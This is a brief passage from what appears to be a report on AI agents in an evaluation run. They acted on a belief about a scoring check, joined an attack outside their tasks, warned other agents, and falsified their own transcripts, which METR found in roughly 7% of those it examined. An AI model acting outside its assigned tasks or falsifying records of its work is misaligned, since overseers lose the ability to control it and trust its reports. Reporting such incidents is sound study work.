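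There is much evidence for this belief besides the attack itself. The agents discussed the supposed check in their messages, described those that had seen a flag too early as "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. This behaviour would be very hard to explain without the belief. The belief doesn't excuse the attack, since agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their tasks.

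The same belief also made the record less reliable. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.
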